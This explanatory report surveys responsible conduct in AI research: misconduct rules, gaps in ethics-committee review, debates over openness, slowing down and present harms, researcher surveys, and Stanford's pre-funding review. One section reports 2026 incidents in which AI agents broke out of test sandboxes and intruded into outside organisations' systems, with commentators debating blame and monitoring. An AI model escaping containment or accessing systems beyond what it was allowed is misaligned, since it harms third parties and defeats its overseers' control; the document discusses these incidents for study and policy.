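# Responsible Conduct in AI Research: What Researchers Disagree About and How Norms for Safe Experiments Can Be Made

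## What research rules cover, and where AI research falls outside them

Research conduct is the way people choose, carry out, report and release a study. Universities, funders and journals have regulated it for decades, largely in response to abuses in medical research and cases of invented data. Those rules also apply to AI researchers, but the officials who wrote them did not consider much of what AI researchers do. For example, a team may study software with no human participants and still affect a great many people. AI researchers therefore have to settle many questions of conduct themselves, and they disagree about the answers.

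### Responsible conduct and responsible innovation

Universities call the traditional core of these duties the responsible conduct of research, and it begins with honesty. US federal rules recognise three kinds of research misconduct. Fabrication is making up data or results. Falsification is manipulating an experiment, or changing or leaving out data, so that the record misrepresents what happened. Plagiarism is taking someone else's ideas, processes, results or words without credit, according to the definition quoted in Ropes & Gray's *ORI Issues Final Changes to Research Misconduct Regulations* (2024). In machine learning, reporting a test score from a run that never took place would be fabrication, and silently dropping the runs in which a method failed could be falsification. The federal definition of misconduct, reproduced in Schaefer, Phillips and Folliard's *Long-Awaited Changes to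 Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, covers proposing and reviewing research as well as performing and reporting it, so a peer reviewer who steals an idea from a submission also commits misconduct.

This rule applies to research funded by the US Public Health Service. In 2024 it had its first major update since 2005, and institutions must apply the new version to allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026, according to *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct* (Mohseni, 2026). The National Science Foundation, which funds much academic computer science, has a separate regulation with the same three offences.

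Honesty also includes declaring conflicts of interest. A professor who evaluates a company's model while consulting for that company should say so in the paper. Jamieson and McNutt's *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science* describes how institutions support such duties: journals collect signed statements of interests, the National Institutes of Health requires its grantees to take training in responsible conduct, and university boards oversee research on people. Protecting the people being studied is the remaining part of the traditional core.

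A team can meet all of these duties and still do harm. An honest paper, with willing participants and every interest declared, may describe a tool that makes fraud cheaper. The wider idea of responsible innovation addresses effects of this kind. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, worked it out partly alongside a publicly funded British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Their framework has four dimensions:

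- Anticipation: asking early what the work could lead to, including uses that nobody intends.
- Reflexivity: researchers examining their own assumptions and motives.
- Inclusion: bringing in people from outside the laboratory whom the work would affect.
- Responsiveness: being ready to change course in light of what the team learns.

A group building a voice-cloning model, for instance, would consider telephone fraud before training the model, talk to banks and likely victims, and be prepared to drop a feature. According to REF's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, the European Commission backed this approach in 2011, when it announced it would reorganise European research policy around "responsible research and innovation".

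Responsible innovation is much harder to enforce than the ban on misconduct. An institution can investigate whether someone invented data, but it is far less clear what it would mean to investigate someone for not anticipating enough. Some people also doubt that technical researchers are the right ones to do the anticipating, and the organisers of the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Seminar* at Oxford made this one of their opening questions.

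### What brings a study before an ethics committee

An ethics committee is a university body that reviews studies on people before they start. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB. Its principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) come from the Belmont Report of 1979. The report followed the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left poor Black men with syphilis untreated to watch the disease progress. The Common Rule, a regulation that many US federal agencies share, turns those principles into procedure.

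The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires a review committee to have at least five members, including at least one from a scientific field, one from a nonscientific field, and one from outside the institution. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. The committee can approve a study, require changes or reject it. To approve a study, it must find, among other things, that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, that the selection of subjects is fair, and that the researchers will seek informed consent (unless the committee waives it under set conditions).

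Whether a study needs this review depends on four questions.

1. Does a federal agency conduct, support or regulate the work? The rule reaches private organisations as well as universities, but only through this link. A company that runs a study with a federal grant is inside. A company spending its own money generally is not.
2. Is it research? The rule's test is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge.
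3. Does it involve a human subject? That means a living individual about whom the investigator either obtains information by intervening or interacting, or obtains identifiable private information. "Private" covers behaviour that people reasonably expect nobody is recording, and information they gave for a specific purpose and expect to stay confidential, such as a medical record.
4. Does an exemption apply? One exemption covers identifiable information that is already publicly available. Another covers information that the investigator records without identifiers, provided the investigator does not contact the people or try to re-identify them. A third covers brief, harmless interventions with consenting adults, such as having them play an online game, under conditions that protect their identity or interests.

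Suppose a chatbot counsels people with depression in a federally funded trial, and the researchers keep transcripts with the participants' names. The trial meets the first three tests and fits no exemption, so a committee has to approve it. Universities often require review even when the federal rules don't. *Ethics of Open Data* (2022) treats all human-subjects research at a university, or in collaboration with one, as subject to committee review, whoever funds it.

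### Where AI research drops out

Most AI studies fail the third question or qualify for an exemption under the fourth. Public data is the clearest example. Text posted on an open web page is usually not "private" under the rule, and a data set that does contain identifiable private information is exempt if it is publicly available. Committees therefore do not generally review the use of public records, personal blogs or social media, as *Ethics of Open Data* notes.

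Recent papers show how routine this is. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist that includes a question about ethics committee approval. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) answers "NA" on the ground that the study only analyses public data by computer. *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates* (2026), which uses de-identified survey data released for public use, also answers "NA". Both answers look correct, because the question concerns research participants and neither study had any.

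Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, point out two problems with treating public data as free to use. People may not agree that researchers can use their posts, and others can sometimes reverse anonymisation. The Common Rule partly addresses the second problem by requiring federal agencies to re-examine what counts as "identifiable" at least every four years, and to consider whether new techniques can turn apparently anonymous data into identifiable data. A language model that could match unsigned posts to named authors would be an obvious technique to consider.

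Studies of software fall outside the rule for a different reason. The rule covers research *about* a living person. Bernstein and colleagues, who work at Stanford, report that committees such as theirs don't count a study of an algorithm as human-subjects research, and conclude that most AI research therefore falls outside review. A team that tests whether a model will write convincing scam emails is studying the model, so the committee has no human subject to protect. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), ethics review is becoming more common in computer science, partly because more of the work involves participants or overlaps with psychology and neuroscience. This helps with user studies but does little for studies of a model on its own.

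Experiments can also affect third parties, meaning people or organisations that never agreed to take part. SACHRP, an advisory committee to the US health department, examined their position in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It found that the regulations contain almost nothing about them, apart from a duty to report unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others" and some protection for fetuses and newborns. Most of its examples involve physical risks. A vaccine trial may expose a participant's partner to infection, and visitors to a dormitory that is testing recycled wastewater may face a risk that only the residents accepted.

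SACHRP recommended that ethics committees identify and reduce risks to bystanders that exceed those of ordinary life. The usual objection is that this is "mission creep", because committees are already overloaded and other offices may understand the hazard better. SACHRP partly agreed and proposed that committees limit the task and rely on expert bodies where these exist, but it denied that the burden justifies ignoring bystanders. The larger difficulty for AI is that the advice concerns studies already under review because they involve human subjects. An experiment with software and no subjects may never reach the committee, even if it puts many bystanders at risk. SACHRP also acknowledged a related gap, which is that findings from data that identifies no one can still harm a group. It left that problem to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors.

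Even a full review covers only some of a study's risks. Under the Common Rule, committees should not weigh "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. There is a reasonable case for this limit, since a committee that could block a study over what readers might later do with it would have considerable power over which ideas people may investigate. But the limit is a serious drawback in a field whose main risks come from how its results are later used. Suppose 200 volunteers argue with a persuasive chatbot. The committee checks that the researchers treat the volunteers properly, but not whether the method will help a propagandist. Bernstein and colleagues describe this as the distinction between risks to human subjects and risks to human society.

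A review committee's approval does not prove good conduct. *Ethics of Open Data* notes that reviews differ greatly between campuses and that committees approved many past studies now regarded as abuses.

US policy is moving towards less review. The health department plans to propose new exemptions from committee oversight, according to the *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), which APLU, an association of public universities, compiled in July. In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (2026) quotes, with strong disapproval, the department's expectation of "a more risk-based application" of the protections. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in a Hebrew article on the Trump administration's plan to ease oversight of human research, adds that the department concedes some studies would receive less oversight, and that it had not published the full text of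 the exemptions by early October. In AI, the exemptions would probably affect user studies, because most other research already falls outside the rules.

### What sets AI research apart

Gaps in coverage matter more because AI research moves quickly and spreads beyond its authors' control. Researchers commonly post a preprint, a paper not yet peer-reviewed, on a public server as soon as they finish writing. Conferences ask authors about ethics, but Bernstein and colleagues note that these requirements apply only at the end of a project, long after the main design choices have been made. A preprint may also make the result public before any conference reviewer reads the paper.

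A model can be copied just as fast. Someone who reads about a dangerous pathogen still needs a laboratory and some skill to make it, but anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, has the model itself, and the authors cannot take it back. The accepted duty to share research therefore conflicts with the accepted duty to prevent misuse. Jamieson and McNutt explain that science depends on access to data, methods and code because nobody can reproduce a result or catch an error without it. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics encourages authors to make code and weights accessible so that others can examine them. It also recommends safeguards for controlled use when a model carries a high risk of misuse, such as making users accept rules of conduct before they get access. An author whose model is both scientifically important and easy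 to abuse has to decide how far to follow each recommendation.

AI research also lets a small team reach an unusually large number of people. A clinical trial recruits its participants one at a time, while a few people with a language model and some social media accounts can address thousands of strangers in a week. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried something like this on a Reddit debating forum without telling its members.

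Companies build the most capable models, and university rules mostly do not cover their laboratories. Some companies have set up their own reviews. Bernstein and colleagues single out the programme that Microsoft Research established in 2013, which considers communities and societies as well as individuals, a breadth they call rare. Company researchers who submit to NeurIPS must follow its code, but if their employer has no formal process for research with human participants, the code accepts an informal equivalent, such as review by peers. Companies that publish nothing do not have to meet this requirement.

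### Some terms

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. Given a bug report, a coding agent opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Researchers often confine an agent to a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep an experiment from affecting anything outside it. In a virtual machine with no internet connection, for example, an agent can attack a dummy web server without touching a real one.

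A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in early 2023 but no longer is. *Internal use* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, such as when engineers have an unreleased model write code for its successor. *Dual-use research* has results that can be used to help or to harm. For example, software that predicts which molecules are toxic lets chemists discard dangerous drug candidates, but it also lets someone search for poisons.

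### The decisions a research team faces

A team planning a risky AI study has to make a series of decisions, roughly in this order:

1. What does the team owe, and to whom? If its duties extend beyond honesty and the people in the study to society at large, should it run the study at all?
2. Who should review the plan before work begins, and who should examine the ethics of the paper before publication?
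3. If the experiment will affect people who have not agreed to take part, may it go ahead, and what must the team tell them?
4. If an agent could reach real systems, how will the team contain it, and who can stop it?
5. Which parts of the work should the team publish? It can release everything at once, proceed in steps with time to watch for harm (staged release), first warn those who can fix a weakness (coordinated disclosure), or hold something back.
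6. What should the public learn about a system while its developers are still building it, or using it only internally? This decision falls mainly to companies.
7. Should the team commit itself to the same practice next time, and press others to adopt it? A practice that enough researchers come to expect of one another becomes a norm, which they keep up through approval, disapproval or formal penalties.

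## What different researchers count as responsible

A research team first has to decide what it owes and to whom. Suppose a university group has trained an agent that finds security holes in software. Four conscientious colleagues might disagree about what the group should do. One says to publish everything so that others can check it. Another would publish the findings but keep the agent private. A third thinks nobody should be building such agents yet, and a fourth asks whether the programmers whose code was used to train it agreed to that use.

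Six positions recur in papers and in researchers' public statements, and many people hold more than one of them:

- Openness is the responsible default, because outsiders can then check the work.
- Caution should rise with the potential for misuse.
- Developers should not build some systems yet, or should slow down.
- Responsibility starts with present harms, such as those to workers, minorities and the people whose data trains the models.
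- AI is a normal technology, so society's resilience matters more than restricting research.
- The duty is ordinary engineering care, and whoever runs an experiment answers for it.

### Openness, and how far caution should limit it

The main argument for openness is that authors miss their own mistakes. If the group reports only that its agent found 40 holes, nobody outside can tell whether the holes were real or whether they were already in the agent's training data. Another argument concerns power. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researchers Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, whose essay MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk* summarises, think the danger comes from the people in a position to control AI rather than from AI directly. They believe the best protection is robust research communities working on the better-understood risks of concrete systems. Those communities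 need access to something they can examine. Kapoor and colleagues, quoted by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, add that open weights make users less vulnerable when a company reverses its strategy.

Release is permanent, though, and people can often check a study with less material than they would need to misuse it. A reader could find many flaws in the group's work from its methods and logs without ever running the agent. Many researchers seem to draw this line. In a 2019 survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said they must always share the trained model. Under this compromise, however, other teams can't fully replicate the result. The argument about power also has a weak point. Varshney,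 whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also quote, warns that open access may be "colonial" if it costs too much to use. A university gains little from a free model if it can't afford the computers to run it.

People who put caution first usually start from openness and ask when to depart from it. Whittlestone and Ovadya, in a 2019 paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite, conclude that the risk depends on what researchers release, when, and to whom. It also depends on the field, and on how the danger of malicious use compares with the danger of concentrating power. The group could therefore describe its methods now, give the agent to a few security teams, and decide about the weights later. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% of researchers agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of publishing before they publish, a practice called pre-publication review.

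But someone has to estimate the potential for misuse in advance, and that person usually has an interest in the answer. Authors who want to publish can persuade themselves that the risk is small. A company that calls its model too dangerous to share may also be protecting a trade secret. The estimates are also crude. Some papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection question the common assumption that more computing power means more capability and so more potential harm. A rule that ties caution to potential misuse works better for the security agent, which the group can test on known software, than for a general-purpose model whose uses nobody can list.

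### Slowing down, or starting with present harms

The case for slowing down is that engineers normally learn from failures, but they can't if the first serious failure kills everyone. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who works on making models behave as people intend, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%.

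In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can postpone it until the world is ready. Its plan would slow research, force companies to disclose more, and spread power across more companies and countries. Researchers interviewed by Huo (2026) in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* similarly complained that the leading companies concentrate on racing one another while safety falls behind. Even the leaders of several AI companies have called for a global slowdown, according to CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"* (2026). A Carnegie Mellon specialist in AI security told CBS that the risk is real but the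 dire warnings are misplaced.

Appeals of this kind met strong opposition in 2023, when thousands of researchers signed public letters about extreme risks from AI, including one calling for a pause in research. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) collects the objections. Some critics suspected prominent signatories of trying to hold back their competitors. Others pointed out that several signatories ran the companies doing the research and could have paused it without asking anyone. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called one letter "openly regulatory interference". The risk could be large even if all these objections to the signatories' motives are right.

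A better objection is that restraint by one developer may achieve little. Saeri, Graham and colleagues point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a developer who slows down alone bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while society at large benefits. This is a reason to favour an agreement over a unilateral pause. In the papers on racing that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed, researchers mostly accept that competition undermines precautions but disagree about whether developers and states can make credible promises to one another. A university group some way behind the frontier faces the narrower question of whether its results would help the leaders go faster.

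Researchers who start from present harms think this whole discussion is focused on the wrong problems. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark, argued that giving priority to a speculative risk of annihilation distracts from protecting vulnerable people and sharing AI's burdens and benefits fairly. He added that it raises the status of the people closest to the technology and suggests rules they would find easy to follow. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker makes a more moderate argument in a paper described in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. She accepts that some dangers, such as nuclear weapons and new infectious diseases, threaten humanity. But she argues that experts assess those dangers alongside the harm already occurring and should do the same with AI, including its part in gender and racial discrimination.

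Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. Money, talent and attention are limited, so on this view work on hypothetical catastrophes delays help for people who already suffer from biased systems. The argument is strongest on evidence, since nobody needs a forecast to show that a hiring tool rejected qualified women. It is weaker on the claim that one concern crowds out the other, because critics would have to show that funders and journalists would otherwise have turned to present harms.

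Roytburg and Miller also set out a reply they call the scoping argument. The argument is that critics who want results need to be more specific, because an engineer can't easily turn a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" into a change to a model's training. Some criticism is already specific enough for a team to act on. For example, Weidinger and colleagues, quoted by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, report a present harm: methods for reducing toxic output have biased models against marginalised groups. This finding also means that a safety measure can hurt the people ethics researchers want to protect.

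### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise behind many calls for restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they contrast their view with utopian and dystopian pictures of AI, both of which treat it as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Both changed society profoundly, but over years of adoption, during which people could adapt.

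They therefore think policy should concentrate on resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, rather than on keeping the technology out of the wrong hands. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so it makes more sense to defend email systems and browsers than to restrict the model. On this view, the group with the security agent should help software maintainers fix holes faster. Keeping the agent secret would matter less, since somebody else will probably build one.

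Resilience depends on having enough time to react to a serious security failure and to fix or reverse it. Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, fears that people may not have that time. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told Hall that security teams have developed their practices against human attackers, who have to sleep, whereas 10,000 agents working together will eventually find a way through. If she is right, AI could still be a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but people would have to adapt to it much faster than they did to electricity.

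### Engineering care and the accidents of 2026

The remaining position is that people who run powerful machinery have to contain it, monitor it and take responsibility for any damage it causes. It doesn't depend on a theory about the future of AI. Recent accidents have given this view many supporters. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

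In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares using such agents to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog in the hope that it will tidy the garden. If the dog jumps the fence and damages cars, nobody says that it has "gone rogue", because the owner should not have attached a dangerous tool to an unpredictable animal. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents. He declined to predict the future and conceded that aligning models looks much harder than his own work, which is partly why he starts with security, where progress is easier.

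Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen also used a dog analogy, in a November conversation among five academics that AIhub (2026) published. She compared the companies to someone who brings an untrainable dog to a playground on a weak leash and, after it bites a child, protests that the dog is "so wild". She thinks people use the term "rogue agent" to escape blame for a badly designed agent in a badly designed environment. Hadi Hosseini of Penn State said that the agents had not been properly tested before release, and Slavkovik replied that the problem is that the testing is being done live.

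Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University was readier to accept the word "rogue". He pointed out that old computer viruses still survive on hardware that nobody has retired, and thought AI systems could build programs that persist in the same way. He still proposed engineering remedies. He said each agent should carry a cryptographic identity, a hard-to-forge digital credential, so that people can identify it and shut it down. He also said every automated system needs a human organisation around it that looks for failures before they become serious. People who work on safety-critical systems have known this for decades, he said, and anyone who runs agents has to accept the need for monitoring.

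Rina Dechter of the University of California, Irvine, asked why OpenAI had not stopped after the first incident, as a company developing a biological product would at the first sign of danger. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol, who approached the question from swarm robotics, noted that roboticists have long worked with agents limited by design, and that an agent with a physical body has a different kind of impact. The group disagreed about whether anyone was being held to account. Dechter thought the question was settled because OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted responsibility. Slavkovik replied that nobody was blaming them, and Dietterich added that nobody was taking them to court "yet".

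Five University of Washington researchers had discussed the same accidents two months earlier, in UW News' *Q&A* (2026), and their answers were further apart:

- Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist, was somewhat alarmed, because companies seem to run complex, interconnected systems without standard safeguards and auditing. She thought the results would not surprise security experts, and that people were sensationalising them as "AI risk".
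- Ryan Calo was suspicious of the timing. He wondered whether OpenAI wanted to look as frightening as Anthropic, and whether Hugging Face wanted attention before Nvidia bought it. He still called the behaviour concerning.
- Noah Smith, the university's vice provost for AI, said that the public had heard about the beast getting out of its cage without learning enough about the cage. Nobody can judge the risk without knowing which tools, permissions and safeguards the agents had.
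- Chirag Shah half agreed with Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the large AI companies, that they are spreading fear to distract from real problems. He also agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that the security threats are real, and saw no contradiction between the two views.
- Aylin Caliskan said that when people give a complex system the means to interact with other complex systems, they should expect unforeseen exploits by default.

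In effect, Smith argues for openness and Roesner for careful engineering. Calo's suspicion resembles his earlier argument that talk of annihilation serves AI companies. Some interviewees may also have become more worried over time. Calo, Shah and Caliskan sat on a June 2023 panel that Bray (2023) covered in *Experts From the University of Washington Say Fear Surrounding AI Technology Is Misplaced*, and by 2026 none of the three dismissed the hacks.

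Whether ordinary care is enough depends partly on how much the models themselves contribute to an incident. Hall reports that in July Anthropic described its incidents as failures of operations more than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth, the company stressed that faulty test setups had made the incidents possible, but that the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to act as they did. Smith read the same September analysis as showing that the behaviour depended heavily on the tools, the access and the setup. Both readings can be true. If the models did contribute, a careful team has to consider which model it runs as well as how well it has built the sandbox.

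### What surveys of researchers have found

Vocal researchers may not be typical, so surveys are a useful check. The largest is *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). Jack Stilgoe, one of its authors, helped devise the responsible innovation framework. The table compares this survey with the older one by Zhang and colleagues and a study of specialists in AI risk.

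| Survey | Dates | Who answered | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 authors from two leading machine learning conferences | 17% of 3,030 people contacted answered at least part |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints, included in the analysis | 7.6% of 99,516 people invited started; about 5.3% finished |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries | 20% of 826 invitees whom the team could track; others joined through open channels |

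In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of respondents wanted the field to prioritize AI safety more, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Part of the rise may be due to the later survey's different definition of safety. Most respondents (58%) strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer took on such work. Only 6% strongly opposed others working on software for military logistics. The survey predates ChatGPT by three years, and its results are now mainly of historical interest.

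O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents to say in their own words what one thing most worried them about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4% of answers, and alignment and control another 4%. Respondents were optimistic overall, with 87% saying that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57% of the public in a British survey the previous year.

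The paper presents the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to a public debate preoccupied with extreme outcomes, and as a sign that researchers see AI as a normal technology. The figure supports the first point better than the second, because a person can name only one top worry, and someone who fears misinformation most may still think there is a real chance of catastrophe. The survey was also done two years before the accidents of 2026. The paper acknowledges that, with a response rate this low, people who like answering questions about AI and society may be overrepresented.

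The same survey offers some support for several of the six positions. Most respondents wanted advanced models to be open source. More than 65% wanted some limit on training with public text and images, such as requiring the creator's permission or allowing creators to opt out. Industry researchers were nearly as likely as academics to insist on explicit permission (43% against 47%). Two thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be accountable for the systems' effects. However, nearly a quarter of the worries concerned what users do with the technology after it leaves the laboratory.

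Saeri and colleagues got far more alarming answers from their specialists. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The panel estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would lead to catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of them. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the average was 21.5%, but it fell to 12% if governments and companies took practical, affordable measures.

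In these estimates, "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, so it includes events far short of extinction. The panelists work on AI risk, some nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they knew best. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give much higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. The panel may be right, but its estimates reflect the views of risk specialists, which may differ from those of the average AI researcher.

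The newest survey suggests that opinion in the wider field has also moved. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This doesn't directly contradict the 2024 result, since a researcher might want a slowdown because of lost jobs or misinformation, but it means that support for slowing down now extends well beyond a few people who have resigned.

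### AI safety and AI ethics

Many of these disagreements are between two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety grew out of concern about systems that escape human control, and safety researchers mostly study the technical behaviour of models. AI ethics draws more on law and the social sciences, and ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and the effects of systems already in use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each community, to see how the two interact. They took the ethics papers from two specialist conferences. Safety has no comparable conference, so they combined an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

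A language model scored each paper on two scales: how directly it addresses the other community's positions, and how far it combines the ideas of both. Of the papers that could be scored, 95.4% fell into a category labeled disengagement. Among the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without connecting them, 59 worked on a shared problem, and 32 attacked the other side's approach. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other side's approach (1.48% against 0.34%). Some of these ethics papers argued, for instance, that people who worry about losing control of AI assume it has abilities that deployed systems often lack.

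The 95.4% figure sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scales don't measure whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on how image classifiers handle noise has no particular reason to discuss labour rights, yet it gets the same label as a paper whose authors avoid the subject on purpose. The scoring was also somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, their initial agreement with the model was only moderate. It became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

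Other evidence does support a real separation. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two communities, so the connection depends on a few people.

The two communities nonetheless share many concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both study why models are hard to interpret, how to keep training data transparent, what happens when real conditions differ from the training data, and how to prevent malicious use. Both consider current governance inadequate. Both also try to work out what people value and how to make systems respect it, although ethics researchers are quicker to ask whose values those are.

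Distrust of tests is perhaps the most useful thing the ethics and safety communities have in common. Among the 163 papers that engaged with the other side, about three quarters of those from each community discussed what an evaluation can prove. In ethics, Eriksson and colleagues complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure. In safety, Levinstein and Herrmann found that a tool meant to detect whether a model "believes" a sentence might be picking up something simpler, such as the word "not". A joint standard for evaluations would help the group with the security agent, whichever of the six positions its members hold.

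Such a standard would have to settle what counts as evidence, and researchers don't agree on that either. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports a survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviews with 17. They broadly agreed that studies with human participants are valuable, but technical researchers tended to value them less and to collaborate less across disciplines. A researcher who trusts only benchmarks may miss harms that interviews with users would reveal.

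### Facts, values and duties

Arguments about responsible research often mix the questions of how likely harm is, whose harm counts, and who must act. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask the field to distinguish disputes about facts from conflicts of values. Separating out duty also helps, because people who agree on facts and values can still disagree about who must do what.

Hubinger's 10% and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread like earlier technologies are both factual estimates, so evidence could in principle bring them closer. In practice this is easier for some risks than for others. Saeri and colleagues found the sharpest disagreement about the most extreme outcomes. Experts can extrapolate from the record of past cybercrime, but they have no past frequency to start from for catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, because none has happened. The group with the security agent is in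 a better position than most, because it can settle part of its argument by measuring how many holes the agent finds that existing tools miss.

Measurement can't settle how the group should weigh a certain harm to a few people now against a small chance of disaster for everyone later. Calo and Hubinger might still disagree even if they accepted the same odds. Value judgements also enter studies that look purely factual. The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used puts a million deaths and the global collapse of democracy in the same top category, though they admit the two may not be equivalent. The scale left out harm to animals and to AI systems, and the panel struggled to rate harm to AI systems.

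Researchers can agree about a danger and still disagree about what they should do. Judging by their public statements, Coxon and Hubinger fear the same outcome for the same reasons, yet Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. One can argue that worried researchers should not help build the thing they fear, or that they can do more good from inside.

The question of who is responsible also arises between organisations. Saeri and colleagues' panel judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Experts agreed less about everyone in between, such as the companies that supply computing power and data. Whether these companies should answer for harm from many interacting AI systems depends on how far back along a chain of causes responsibility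 should reach, which more data would not decide.

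## Getting a study reviewed before it starts and before it is published

A team that can't agree about a risky project can ask outsiders to examine it. Outsiders have the most influence when the team needs money and when it wants to publish. Reviewers who see the plan at the funding stage can still change the experiment. Conference reviewers see far more projects, because most machine learning researchers submit to conferences regardless of who funded the work, but by then the team has usually finished the experiment.

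### Stanford's review before funding

Early ethics review examines a project's risks to society before the work begins or is funded. A well-documented example is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR). The university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which makes the grants, says the ESR began as a one-year pilot in spring 2020. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the process, tied it to funding because researchers often seek money, and a voluntary service would have reached only people who already cared about these risks.

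The process has six steps:

1. Researchers attach a statement to their grant proposal, about one page long for a small grant. In the first part they describe the project's risks to society as a whole, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. In the second they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain which design decisions put the principles into practice.
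2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and forwards only those it wants to fund.
3. Two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the score.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some projects straight away and asks the other teams to respond.
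5. Those teams reply and commit themselves to specific changes. The panel's chairs handle the correspondence, so the colleagues who wrote the first comments can remain anonymous.
6. The panel recommends for or against funding, and HAI makes the final decision.

The exchange with the panel takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The panel began to require design decisions after some early applicants named a danger but only argued that it was unlikely.

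One of the first large grants was for AI tutors. The panel noticed that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged over the long term might learn to focus on students likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The team agreed to design the system for use with a teacher in the room, to test it with diverse groups of students, and to consult experts in educational equity throughout.

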